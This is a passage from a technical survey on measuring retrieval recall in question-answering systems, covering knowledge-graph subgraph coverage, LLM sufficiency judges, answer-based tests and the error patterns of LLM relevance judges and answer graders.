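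| Links in the query | Source | All questions | Without counts | Every answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LC-QuAD | 46 | 46 | 46 (100%) |
| 2 | LC-QuAD | 36 | 36 | 30 (83%) |
| 3 | QALD | 29 | 23 | 11 (48%) |
| 4 | QALD | 12 | 11 | 4 (36%) |
| 5 or 6 | QALD | 2 | 1 (inferred) | 1 (inferred) |
| **Total** | | **125** | **117** | **92 (79%)** |

The published totals seem inconsistent. The figures for one to four links add up to 91 of 116, but the overall figure is 92 of 117. The figures by source, 76 of 82 for LC-QuAD and 16 of 43 for QALD, add up to 92 of 125. These totals are consistent if the figures by source include questions whose answer is a count and if, as assumed in the table, one of the two longest questions is a count question and the other is fully covered. In that case, Canedo excluded eight questions, not the seven stated, and QALD's coverage without the count questions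 is 16 of 35, or 46%, instead of 37%.

Canedo warns that the data can't show whether longer paths caused the fall from 100% to 36%, because all the questions with one or two links come from LC-QuAD and all the longer ones from QALD. QALD questions also have more answers, 7.7 on average against 3.1 for LC-QuAD, and the check requires all of them to be present. Only seven of the 125 sets contained none of the answers, so a check that accepted any one answer would give a much higher figure. The 36% is also very uncertain because it comes from only 11 questions with four links.

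Some of the failures came from matching the wrong entity. For "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?", the set contained triples about Alexander von Humboldt, the racing driver Jenson Button and the politician Alex Salmond. Canedo also checked whether the recorded path led from the question's entity to the answer. In three of the 11 fully covered questions with three links, it didn't, even though the answer was in the set. Excluding these three lowers coverage at three links from 11 of 23 to 8 of 23, or 35%.

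A test that treats such sets as complete would count answers the reader never received as the reader's mistakes. This could affect about a fifth of the questions here. Canedo kept the sets unchanged because all the experiments had used them, and repeated one main comparison on only the 92 fully covered questions.

### Subgraph size

A system could reach 100% lookup recall by returning the whole graph, so a recall figure means little without the number of triples returned. Even a search limited to a few links from the question's entity can return thousands of triples. If every node has 20 links and none overlap, there are 20 triples within one link of the entity, 420 within two and 8,420 within three.

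Some nodes have thousands of links. In *Efficient LLM-based Subgraph Retrieval for Multi-Hop Knowledge Base Question Answering*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the example question "What language did Jewish people speak?" The Freebase node for Jewish people has 5,308 links, of which 5,149 lead to individual people and 25 to languages. A lookup that returns them all has perfect recall, but less than 0.5% of its triples are useful. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues plot answer coverage against subgraph size. On WebQSP, their method covered nearly all the answers at a size of 5,000 and every answer at 10,000, while the other methods needed larger subgraphs to get close.

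Li and colleagues counted the first 100 triples for SubgraphRAG and the similarity ranking, which gives these two an advantage in recall because the other retrievers returned fewer triples on average. On a second set of questions, SubgraphRAG still did better when they cut its output to the sizes the other retrievers returned, so the extra triples don't explain its lead there.

The space that triples take up in the prompt depends on their format as well as their number. In Canedo's test, 50 triples took 644 tokens on average when written as plain sentences and 2,383 in N-Triples, a standard format that writes out web addresses for each part. At those rates, the 5,308 links of the Freebase node would take about 68,000 tokens as sentences and 253,000 in N-Triples. A recall figure should come with the number of tokens as well as the number of triples, particularly if the system then cuts the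 text to fit.

### Answers that the graph doesn't store

Canedo left out the count questions because their answers could not appear in a set of triples. A graph stores one triple for each film a director made, but it usually has no node for the number of films. Checking for the answer node therefore records a miss even when the lookup returned every film, unless the same number happens to appear in another triple. Averages, differences and yes/no answers have the same problem. If a question asks for a company's average closing price in March, `get_price_history` returns the daily prices, and the reader has to calculate the average. Some numbers, however, are stored directly, such as the 76 floors of 8 Spruce Street.

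Comparison questions cause the opposite error, as they do in text matching. For the question about Niels Bohr and Max Born, a lookup that finds the node for Max Born counts as a hit on answer entities even if it has returned neither birth date.

Partial credit is also misleading for counts. If a lookup returns 11 of a director's 12 films, its triple recall is 92%, but a reader who counts them will get the wrong answer. If the test set includes a formal query for each question, a tester can run it on the retrieved triples alone and compare the result with the reference answer. This test requires all 12 films for the count and both dates for the comparison, and it rejects the filming location of *Inception* as evidence of where its director was born. If the interface returns only the count, the tester can compare it directly with the reference answer.

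## Asking a language model whether the results are sufficient

A tester can run a formal query on retrieved triples but not on retrieved text, so a person or a language model has to read the passages and decide whether they answer the question. With thousands of questions, a language model usually does this. Much recent work on these sufficiency judges starts from the definition in Joren and colleagues' *Sufficient Context*.

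### A definition without a reference answer

The retrieved text C is sufficient for a question Q if there is some answer A′ to Q that is plausible given the information in C. "Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of thing. For example, the answer to a question about where somebody was born must be a place.

Entailment is a different test, which checks whether the answer to Q, given C, is the recorded answer A. If C entails A, C is also sufficient, because A can serve as A′. But C can be sufficient without entailing A, since it may give a definite answer other than the recorded one. For example, the reference answer may be about one person and the retrieved page about another person with the same name.

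The definition is too generous if taken literally, because a page about a painter's studio in Lyon makes "Lyon" a plausible birthplace. Joren and colleagues add a stricter description, under which the text must contain everything necessary for a definitive answer. Text is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if it leaves out specialised knowledge the question requires.

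### Several hops and ambiguous wording

The first four rows of this table are examples the paper uses to explain the definition. The last two are its judge's verdicts on real test questions.

| Question | Retrieved text | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Bob born? | Bob's mother was born in New York. | no |
| What sport does Mia play? | Mia from New York plays basketball. Mia from California plays volleyball. | yes |
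| What country does Ali live in? | Ali lives in Paris. | no |
| What country does Ali live in? | Ali lives in Paris. This weekend Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. | yes |
| Which role did the star of *Claudine's Return* play in *Married... with Children*? | A list of actresses, without their roles in the series | no |
| Who was the original voice of the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*? | *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* is a video game. Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons. | no |

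A judge may combine several facts from the text, but it may not add a fact that the text lacks. The earlier pair of facts about Alice and her children was enough to answer the question, but the birthplace of Bob's mother isn't enough to show where Bob was born.

The question about Mia is ambiguous, but the text contains the answer for both Mias. A reader that picks only one of them can still give the wrong sport. The text about Ali is ambiguous because Paris could be in France or Texas, which would change the answer, but the train journey shows which Paris is meant.

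To use the train journey, a judge has to know that Marseille is in France and that no train runs there from Texas, so the definition allows some background knowledge. The connection between *Mickey's Safari* and Mickey Mouse seems just as obvious, yet the judge rejected that text because it didn't state the connection. Excluding "specialised" knowledge doesn't settle such cases, because two careful people could disagree about what counts as specialised. A recall figure from a sufficiency judge therefore depends on how much background knowledge the judge allows.

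Questions with a false premise need their own rule. If a question asks for the name of Taylor Swift's rap album, no text could be sufficient on a literal reading, not even a complete discography, because no such album exists. Joren and colleagues excluded such questions when they applied their judge to FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts.

### What the judge receives and returns

The prompt gives the judge the question, the retrieved text and an assumed date for the question. Without the date, the judge couldn't tell whether a page from 2008 about the tallest building is still current. It also contains one worked example, a question about the year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The accompanying text names the British Railways Board as publisher and gives its dates as 1963 to 2001, so the correct label is "sufficient".

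The judge first lists the smaller questions it has to answer, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic. It answers them one by one, writes an explanation, and returns 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. A person who doubts a verdict can read the explanation to see which fact the judge relied on. *The RAT* (2026) uses a much simpler prompt, with the question, the documents, and an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No" without explanation. This costs less to run, but gives the reader no explanation to check.

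In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) ask for two labels, one for whether the answer seems to be present and one for whether the results are clear or could refer to several different things. Under this scheme, the page about the two Mias is probably sufficient but unclear.

Their judge also receives the agent's search query instead of the user's question. If a user asks about the price of a Volkswagen Tiguan and the agent searches for the price of a Toyota RAV4, the judge counts a page with the RAV4's price as sufficient. These labels show whether each search returned what the agent searched for, so a tester can't use them to measure recall for the original question.

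A yes-or-no label also can't represent partial answers. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gives the example of a student who asks whether a foreign degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether a grade average is high enough. If the text covers only the degree and the English score, Joren and colleagues' scheme labels it insufficient. Mohammadi mentions a newer benchmark that grades evidence on five levels. How partial cases are treated matters for recall, as in Kochergin and Konovalov's test.

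### Judging with the reference answer

In CRAG, Llama 3 70B received the reference answer along with the question and the pages, and Kochergin and Konovalov's judges received it too. The reference answer gives the judge something definite to look for and lets it reject a page that gives a wrong answer. But the judge also rejects a correct page if the reference answer is wrong or out of date.

In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026) found such a case in a test set on Mexican financial regulation. The reference answer gave a tax amount that the government had since replaced, while the retrieved statute gave the current one. All four models they had tested by then answered with the current amount and were marked wrong.

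In one evaluation, AI agents checked whether the retrieved text contained every fact in the reference answer. The search returned at least one passage above a similarity threshold for 135 of 191 questions. The text contained all the facts for 98 of these questions, some for 13, and none for 22. The other two were set aside as defective. Counting any result above the threshold as a hit gives a recall of 71%, while counting only complete evidence gives 51%. On an earlier version of the system, one change raised the number of questions with a result from 25 to 44 out of 50, but the number whose results contained the answer rose by only one.

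The agents had to quote the words that supported each verdict, and a program found every quotation in the retrieved text. That rules out invented quotations, though a real quotation may still not support the verdict. No person checked the labels, and the agents could see how several models had answered and how those answers had scored, which may have influenced them.

Joren and colleagues chose not to give their judge the reference answer, so errors in the reference answers don't affect its labels. But the judge can then count text with a wrong or outdated answer as sufficient.

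Suppose a search finds the correct answer to 70 of 100 questions, a definite but wrong answer to eight, and no definite answer to the rest. A perfect judge reports a recall of 78% without reference answers and 70% with correct ones. If the reference answers to five of the 70 are out of date, it reports 65%.

A third label could help find the disagreements. *SURE-RAG* (2026) describes a method that takes a question, a candidate answer and the retrieved passages, and labels the answer supported, refuted or insufficiently covered. If a tester enters the reference answer as the candidate, "refuted" marks the questions where the passages conflict with the reference answer, and a person can check just those. The method's average F1 score over the three labels was 0.91 on a test built from HotpotQA. The refuted answers in that test were made by altering correct ones, and they may be easier to detect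 than answers that have gone out of date.

### The test on 115 labelled cases

To check their judge, Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of question and text as sufficient or insufficient, without looking at the reference answers. They drew the pairs from four sets of factual questions (PopQA, FreshQA, Natural Questions and EntityQuestions) and deliberately made them hard. Even the insufficient texts often mention the person or thing the question is about.

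They compared five methods. Two used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, which judged the pairs once with the worked example in its prompt and once without. FLAMe, a smaller Google model trained for evaluation, judged the text in chunks. An entailment model checked whether the text supported the reference answer, and a program checked whether the text contained that answer's wording.

The paper reports accuracy, precision and recall for each method. A split of 62 sufficient and 53 insufficient cases reproduces all these figures, and gives the following counts:

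| Method | Uses the reference answer | Sufficient cases accepted (sensitivity) | Insufficient cases rejected (specificity) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | no | 58 of 62 (93.5%) | 49 of 53 (92.5%) | 93.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | no | 54 of 62 (87.1%) | 46 of 53 (86.8%) | 87.0% |
| FLAMe | no | 58 of 62 (93.5%) | 43 of 53 (81.1%) | 87.8% |
| Entailment model | yes | 45 of 62 (72.6%) | 50 of 53 (94.3%) | 82.6% |
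| Answer text matching | yes | 47 of 62 (75.8%) | 46 of 53 (86.8%) | 80.9% |

(Another table in the paper implies 63 sufficient cases and 52 insufficient ones, but one case makes little difference.)

As the definitions predict, the entailment model rarely accepts an insufficient text but rejects more than a quarter of the sufficient ones, probably in part because some of them support a different answer. Its accuracy is slightly inflated because Joren and colleagues chose its cut-off score to give the best F1 on these same 115 cases. The last row tests text matching against human labels, which is rarely done. The recorded wording was missing from about a quarter of the sufficient texts and present in about an eighth of the insufficient ones.

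The figures are imprecise because they come from only 115 cases. For the best method, the 95% intervals are about 87% to 96% for accuracy, 85% to 97% for sensitivity, and 82% to 97% for specificity. Adding the worked example corrected a net seven verdicts, so its effect could be much smaller or larger than six points.

The FLAMe prompt is worth checking before reuse because the printed version attaches the wrong description to each label. For example, it describes "sufficient" as meaning that the documents are not sufficient. FLAMe still got 87.8% right, so either this is a printing error or the model relied on the label names instead of the descriptions.

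### Newer judges

Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from May 2024 and is long out of date. More recent tests cover newer judges, but they use different questions and often different kinds of labels.

In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) gave Joren and colleagues' prompt to GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model from OpenAI. They built pairs of cases from six question sets, each with one sufficient and one insufficient case. In some pairs, they made the text insufficient by deleting a passage that the question depends on or replacing it with a related one. In others, they kept the text and changed the question to one that the text doesn't answer.

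They scored the judge by *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which it rates the sufficient case higher, with ties counting half. For a judge that only answers yes or no, this works out as the average of its sensitivity and specificity over the pairs:

pairwise accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

GPT-6 Luna scored 78.4%, while the same average for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 115 cases is 93.0%. The two sets of cases differ, so the lower score doesn't mean that judges have got worse. Each insufficient case in the newer test is close to a sufficient one and may differ from it by a single missing passage. On NeoQA, where the news events are invented and a question can come with up to 120 passages, the judge scored only 67.6%. So 93% isn't a safe figure to assume for other questions.

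Chen, Hua and Xiao also tested the judge on real search results. They ran two retrievers on the same questions, took the first five passages from each, and kept the 3,149 pairs in which one set contained all the listed evidence and the other didn't. GPT-6 Luna scored 80.0%. Kochergin and Konovalov found that a set without all the listed passages can still contain the answer in other passages. The judge loses credit for a correct verdict in those cases, so the true figure may be higher.

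Small models are much less reliable with this prompt. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 54.0% on the constructed pairs, barely better than guessing. Chen, Hua and Xiao's own method, RINSE, combines three small models that each detect a different kind of gap, and it scored 83.7%. RINSE returns a score instead of a verdict, so a tester has to choose a cut-off before using it to count hits, and that choice changes the recall figure.

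*SkillPager* (2026) selects parts of an instruction document for an AI agent, and a language model judges whether the selection contains the steps and settings that a task needs. The model judged each case three times, and the majority verdict was used. On 96 cases with human labels, this verdict agreed with people 82% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of .65. Agreement was 85% when all three runs gave the same verdict and 79% when they split two to one. Half of the sample was deliberately made up of split votes, so agreement on ordinary cases is probably closer to 85%. The runs split even though the model's settings were meant to give the same output every time.

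Some judges err mostly in one direction. *S2G-RAG* (2026) trains a judge to decide whether a system should answer or search again. On HotpotQA, the judge had a false-positive rate of 6.4% but rejected 31.6% of the sufficient cases. This may suit a system that can search again, but a tester who used this judge to measure recall would miss nearly a third of the hits.

Giving the judge the reference answer doesn't remove these errors. When Kochergin and Konovalov tested phi-4 as a judge on the reference documents, it labelled them as not supporting the answer for 59 of 858 questions, or 7%. Qwen3-14B did so for 56.

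The agreement figures in Shao and colleagues are harder to interpret. GPT-5 reached a kappa of .75 with expert annotators, and the experts reached .81 with one another. But these are averages over all the labels, including those for the type of reasoning in each step, so they don't show how well GPT-5 judged sufficiency.

### The share of sufficient cases in three question sets

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro with the worked example to label three question sets, with up to 6,000 tokens of text per question. Only one of the three results measures a search:

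| Question set | Where the text came from | Questions | Judged sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | web pages that the set's authors picked to support the answers | 452 | 77.4% |
| HotpotQA | the first five passages from a vector search of Wikipedia | 500 | 44% |
| MuSiQue | the 20 passages supplied with each question | 500 | 44.6% |

The HotpotQA figure is that retriever's recall at five, and it depends heavily on which questions the tester uses. Joren and colleagues found the results sufficient for over 88% of HotpotQA's training questions and 44% of the development questions they used for the test.

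A search engine can't have caused the missing 22.6% for FreshQA, because no search was run. Some pages may have changed since they were chosen, and extraction or cutting may have lost some text. The judge's mistakes could account for a few more points.

The strangest result is for MuSiQue, where the judge found 55.4% of the cases insufficient, even though the questions come from the part of the set that its builders call answerable and the supplied passages are supposed to include the evidence. If the builders were right about every question, a judge with a sensitivity of 93.5% would have rejected about 6%. Either many of the answers don't follow from their passages under the strict definition, or the judge often fails to connect facts across 20 passages. The 115 labelled cases can't settle this, because none of them came from MuSiQue or HotpotQA.

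GPT-6 Luna scored 78.8% on pairs from MuSiQue, so its sensitivity and specificity add up to 157.6%. Since specificity can't exceed 100%, it must have accepted at least 57.6% of the answerable cases, weighted by pairs. That is more than Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted, so at least some of the 55.4% were probably Gemini's mistakes.

### Testing by answering

A tester can have a model answer the question from the retrieved text and then grade the answer, instead of asking the model whether the text is sufficient. If the answer is right, the text presumably contained it.

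Alinejad, Kumar and Vahdat (2024), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Component in LLM-Based Question Answering Systems*, call their version LLM-retEval. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the question from the retrieved passages.
2. The same model answers it from the passage that annotators recorded as containing the answer. It does this three times, to capture different correct answers.
3. Another model compares the answers and returns "Yes" if they match.

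The comparison in step 3 is meant to remove the effect of the reader, since the same model answers both times. They ran it on 2,889 questions from Natural Questions with a vector search over Wikipedia:

| | First result | First five | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the recorded passage | 49.8% | 79.2% | 86.5% |
| Answer matched the one from the recorded passage (LLM-retEval) | 64.8% | 76.7% | 78.6% |
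| Answer matched the reference answer | 66.6% | 77.8% | 79.6% |

With one search result, LLM-retEval scores 15 points higher than passage matching. Some of that gap is a real correction, because passages not listed as correct also contained the answers. For a question about where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*, the search returned an unlisted passage that places them in Tulsa, Oklahoma. But some of the gap may come from questions the model could answer without the passages, and the setup has no run without passages to measure this.

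With ten results, LLM-retEval's score is eight points lower than passage matching's, partly because extra passages can mislead the model. One question was which regions have most of Africa's oil and gas. The first five results included the recorded passage on Nigeria and the Niger delta and another on the Horn of Africa, and the model answered "Nigeria, Horn of Africa". Alinejad and colleagues blame the search for returning a distracting passage. That is reasonable if the aim is to improve the whole system, but the question still counts as a hit under answer recall because the results contained the needed fact.

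The paper presents it as a strength that LLM-retEval stays within two points of final accuracy at every k. The two scores are almost guaranteed to be close, because both rows grade the same answers and differ only in what they compare them to. A measure that always matches final accuracy can't show whether the search or the reader needs work, which is the reason for measuring recall separately.

Farzi and Dietz (2024), in *EXAM++*, apply the idea to broad topics. They write a list of exam questions for each topic, by hand or with ChatGPT, and then test which of them the retrieved passages can answer:

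coverage = number of exam questions that at least one passage answers / number of exam questions

A model answers each exam question from one passage at a time. Either a program checks the answers against the answer key, allowing small differences in spelling, or a second model decides whether they are as correct as the answers in the key. For a question about what happens to the water table during very wet periods, the key has "rise", and the second model also accepted "increase" and "be higher".

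Reading one passage at a time has the same weakness as judging one at a time. The grading rules also treat the reply "no" as a sign that the passage can't answer the question, so every yes/no question whose correct answer is "no" would count as a miss.

Farzi and Dietz also offer a shortcut in which the model gives no answer and only rates, from 0 to 5, how well the passage answers the question. This avoids having to match different wordings, but it amounts to a sufficiency judge with a finer scale, and nothing checks whether the answer the model relies on is correct.

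### What each test mistakes for retrieval

Even if the judges and graders made no mistakes of their own, the tests would disagree about some cases:

| What happened | Did the search find the true answer? | Judge without reference answer | Judge with reference answer | Model answers, graded against the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text has the current answer, but the reference answer is out of date | yes | hit | miss | miss |
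| The text has an outdated answer, and the reference answer is current | no | hit | miss | miss, unless the model knows better |
| The text lacks the answer, but the model learned it in training | no | miss | miss | hit |
| The text lacks the answer to a yes/no question, and the model guesses | no | miss | miss | hit about half the time |
| The text has the answer, but a distracting passage misleads the model | yes | hit | hit | miss |

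A tester can reduce the effect of training knowledge by telling the model to answer only from the text. How well this works depends on the model and the text. Mohammadi tested two models on questions whose reference material covered only some parts of each question. Without such an instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim for 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding a one-sentence instruction reduced these rates to 0% and 6%.

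Chen, Hua and Xiao had much less success when they told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the insufficient cases, and the worst of them refused 30% of the sufficient ones. The insufficient texts in their test often differ from a sufficient one by a single passage, which probably makes the missing information harder to notice than in Mohammadi's 30 hand-written cases.

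Running the same questions without any text is a useful control, but the instruction affects that result too. Kochergin and Konovalov's reader failed without documents mostly because it followed the instruction and declined to answer. This shows that its correct answers came from the documents, but not that the model lacked the knowledge.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, accept the dependence on the model and build it into the definition. They measure how sufficient a text is by how often a particular model answers correctly from it. The model answers K times, and the share of correct answers is the score:

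sufficiency = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The same text can therefore be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another. Their reason is that a system deciding whether to answer or to search again needs to know how likely it is to be right, whatever the source of its knowledge. Chen, Hua and Xiao take the opposite view, that sufficiency belongs to the question and the passages and not to the model that reads them.

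The second view works better for estimating recall. Under Li, Shung and Stadie's definition, replacing the reader with a more knowledgeable one would raise a search's recall even if the search returned exactly the same pages.

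## Where sufficiency judgements go wrong

A recall figure from a sufficiency judge includes the judge's mistakes, and researchers have done little testing of what causes them in sufficiency judges. Most experiments instead use a *relevance judge*, which grades how well a passage serves a search query, or an *answer grader*, which compares an answer with the reference answer. Each does part of a sufficiency judge's work, so a sufficiency judge will probably make similar errors, though not necessarily at the same rates.

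| Cause of error | Judges tested | Likely effect on the recall figure |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting too readily | sufficiency and relevance judges | too high |
| Missing an inference | sufficiency judges | too low |
| Reacting to length or repeated query words | relevance judges | either |
| Following parametric knowledge instead of the text | answer graders | either |
| Using the same kind of model to search and to judge | relevance judges | too high |

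### Leniency

Sufficiency judges can be too lenient or too strict. The small judges that Kochergin and Konovalov tested accepted up to 31% of results taken from unrelated dialogues, while the judge in *S2G-RAG* rejected nearly a third of the sufficient cases.

The pattern is more consistent among relevance judges. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models passages that TREC's human assessors had graded from 0 to 3 in 2019 and 2020. Grades 2 and 3 mean the passage contains at least part of an answer, so this test is closer to a test of sufficiency than one based on topic would be. On a yes/no scale, the models overrated 19% to 45% of the passages and underrated 2% to 11%.

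Both figures are shares of all passages, although a judge can overrate only the irrelevant ones and underrate only the relevant ones. Yu and colleagues don't give the share of relevant passages, but it follows from their error rates and kappas, and comes to about 27% for 2019. The error rates for that year are then:

| Judge | Overrated (of all passages) | Underrated (of all passages) | Irrelevant passages accepted | Relevant passages rejected |
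|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 38% | 4% | 52% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 22% | 7% | 30% | 28% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21% | 6% | 28% | 23% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19% | 11% | 26% | 41% |

Only Gemma is clearly lenient. Llama rejected a larger share of the relevant passages than it accepted of the irrelevant ones, and it overrated more passages than it underrated only because most passages were irrelevant. In a recall test on hard questions, most results are also insufficient, so wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections there too.

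Qwen wrongly judges a useless passage sufficient 28% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, judging five useless passages one at a time would produce at least one false hit 81% of the time.

On the full scale from 0 to 3, the models overrated 45% to 67% of the passages. They rarely gave irrelevant passages the top grade but often gave them a 1 or 2. A yes/no question therefore suits these models better than a graded one.

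The models' confidence does little to help find the errors. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the label it chose. On the 2019 passages, Gemma's confidence averaged .987 when it correctly accepted a passage and .989 when it wrongly accepted one. Llama had the widest gap, on the 2020 passages, averaging .908 for correct acceptances and .870 for wrong ones. A tester who sent only the low-confidence verdicts to a person for review would miss most of the mistakes.

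The models did better at comparing two passages. Yu and colleagues showed the models each pair in both orders and asked which passage was better. In 24% to 45% of the pairs, the model changed its choice when the order changed, and in about three quarters of those cases its confidence exceeded .95 both times. When the choice stayed the same, that choice was right in 85% to 93% of the pairs.

### Passage length and repeated query words

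Yu and colleagues also tested what the grades depend on by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages as summaries, as longer versions, and in the active or passive voice. They kept only the rewrites that Gemini itself judged to have the same meaning. Voice made almost no difference. All four models gave the summaries lower grades. Lengthening passages raised the grades of those that had started low, but sometimes lowered the grades of highly relevant ones.

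Some of the lower grades for summaries may be correct, because a summary can drop the detail that answers the query without changing the general meaning. But if sufficiency judges also give longer text higher grades for its length, comparing snippets with full pages will exaggerate the benefit of reading full pages.

In another experiment, they took passages that both the people and the model had graded irrelevant, and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentences were:

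| Added sentence | Answers the query | Resulting grades |
|---|---|---|
| Orange cyprinids keep increasing in size throughout their lives | yes | mostly 1 or 2, rarely 3 |
| The terms "goldfish" and "grow" are an example of word grouping | no | higher for some models; Qwen mostly stayed at 0 |
| "do goldfish grow" | no | often 3; Gemma gave a 3 to most passages, Mistral and Qwen to fewer |

A sound judge would accept a passage with the first sentence and reject the other two. Some models graded a passage that repeated the query higher than one that answered it in other words. Text matching similarly rewards a passage for repeating the words of the answer, whether or not it answers the query.

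Web pages often repeat a question without answering it, including some forum threads with no replies and some pages that exist mainly to attract searches. A sufficiency judge that behaved like Gemma would count many of these pages as hits. All four models are small, with three to eight billion parameters, and Qwen, the largest, was among the least affected.

### Missing inferences

Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, found that simple prompts for judging sufficiency work on factual questions but frequently fail when the answer requires reasoning beyond what the text states. Their alternative has the model guess several times what information is missing, find what the guesses have in common, and reread the text to check whether that information is absent. This gave more accurate labels than the simpler prompts they compared it with, both on questions that need one fact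 and on questions that combine several.

Failures of this kind might partly explain why Joren and colleagues' judge labelled so few of the MuSiQue cases sufficient. These failures lower measured recall most on multi-step questions, where search is already likely to be weakest.

### Following parametric knowledge

What a judge model learned in training can distort its verdict in two ways. If the text leaves out a fact the model learned, the model may supply the missing fact and accept the text as sufficient. If the text contradicts what the model learned, the model may reject the text even though it supports the reference answer.

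Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, report a case of the first kind from an LLM relevance judge. The query asked what Marius changed in the Roman empire. One document contained clues that fit Marius, such as his rise from the lower class to command of the army, but never named him. The model gave it the top grade, while the human assessor graded it irrelevant. The model presumably recognised Marius from its training, and a reader without that knowledge couldn't have used the document.

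Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, measured a related fault in 39 open models answering questions from a supplied text. Each question had two versions of the text, one sufficient and one with key information changed or removed. Gemma-4-31B answered 23% of the questions with insufficient text and declined 7% of those with sufficient text. Qwen3.6-27B answered 28% of the questions with insufficient text when it didn't use step-by-step reasoning and 57% when it did. Some of the unsupported answers were correct, which suggests that they came from what the models had learned in training.

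These models were answering questions rather than judging sufficiency, and a prompt that asks directly whether anything is missing may work better. Still, the effect of reasoning is a concern for sufficiency judges, because they often have to reason before giving a label.

The evidence for the second way comes from answer graders. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 models to grade against whatever reference they received. If the question is who the best goalkeeper is and the reference is changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, the grader should accept "Jens Lehmann" and reject "Gianluigi Buffon". The replacements were either *random* (any answer of the same type from the test set, such as a person who never played football) or *plausible* (a believable wrong answer).

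Each test had equal numbers of answers that matched the reference and answers that didn't, so a grader that rejected everything would score 50%. The accuracies on SciQ, a set of science questions, were:

| Grader | Original reference | Random replacement | Original reference | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
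| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

(The two kinds of replacement used slightly different questions, so each has its own original accuracy.)

The graders mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the replaced reference. Three results suggest that parametric knowledge was the cause. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement was the grader's own answer to the question. It was larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. It was small for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

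Changing the prompt helped only in part. On Natural Questions with random replacements, a more direct instruction cut GPT-4o's drop from 37 points to 23. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop on SciQ from 49 points to 66, although it helped the model handle plausible replacements.

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models don't solve the problem. That holds for the sizes they compared within the Llama and Qwen families, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. The plausible replacements also resemble the errors in real test sets more closely, since a wrong reference answer there is usually out of date rather than absurd.

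Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found the same fault in GPT-4o on a much smaller sample. They had people and GPT-4o grade 50 answers to questions whose source text contradicted common knowledge. The average kappa was .79 between GPT-4o and the people and .90 among the people. One text claimed that honey with vinegar, sandpaper and motor oil all relieve toothache. The question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the model's answer matched the reference answer, "Yes". GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous.

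They suspect that newer models may be worse. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, a plausible text that contradicted that knowledge cut its accuracy from 89% to 34%. GPT-5.2 followed the text when it should have ignored it, which is the reverse of GPT-4o's mistake. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the text alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible text that contradicted its knowledge than with a text that agreed with it. However, they tested GPT-5.2 only as a reader, and Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-5 as a grader suggest the opposite.

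For recall, such rejections are rare if the reference answers are correct and current, because the text, the reference and the model then usually agree. They are more common when the test set contains invented facts, recent changes the model hasn't learned, or outdated references. A judge without a reference answer could still reject a text for contradicting what it learned, but none of these experiments measured how often that happens.

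### Rankings that survive wrong labels

Despite these errors, model labels often rank search systems in nearly the same order as human labels do. Microsoft's Bing has used language models alongside human experts for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) describes Bing's method and concludes that the models are as accurate as human labellers for evaluating systems. The published test used a private version of GPT-4 on a TREC collection from 2004. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) released *UMBRELA*, an open program that reproduces the method, and found that its labels correlated highly with existing rankings on TREC data from 2019 to 2023.

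A stricter test came in the 2024 TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation, which used new questions from Bing's logs. Upadhyay and colleagues compared UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, with human assessors on 27 questions and 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

share of pairs in the opposite order = (1 − τ) / 2

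A τ of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that half of the pairs are reversed.

| Measure | τ for whole systems | Average τ for single questions |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG, first 20 results | .89 | .55 |
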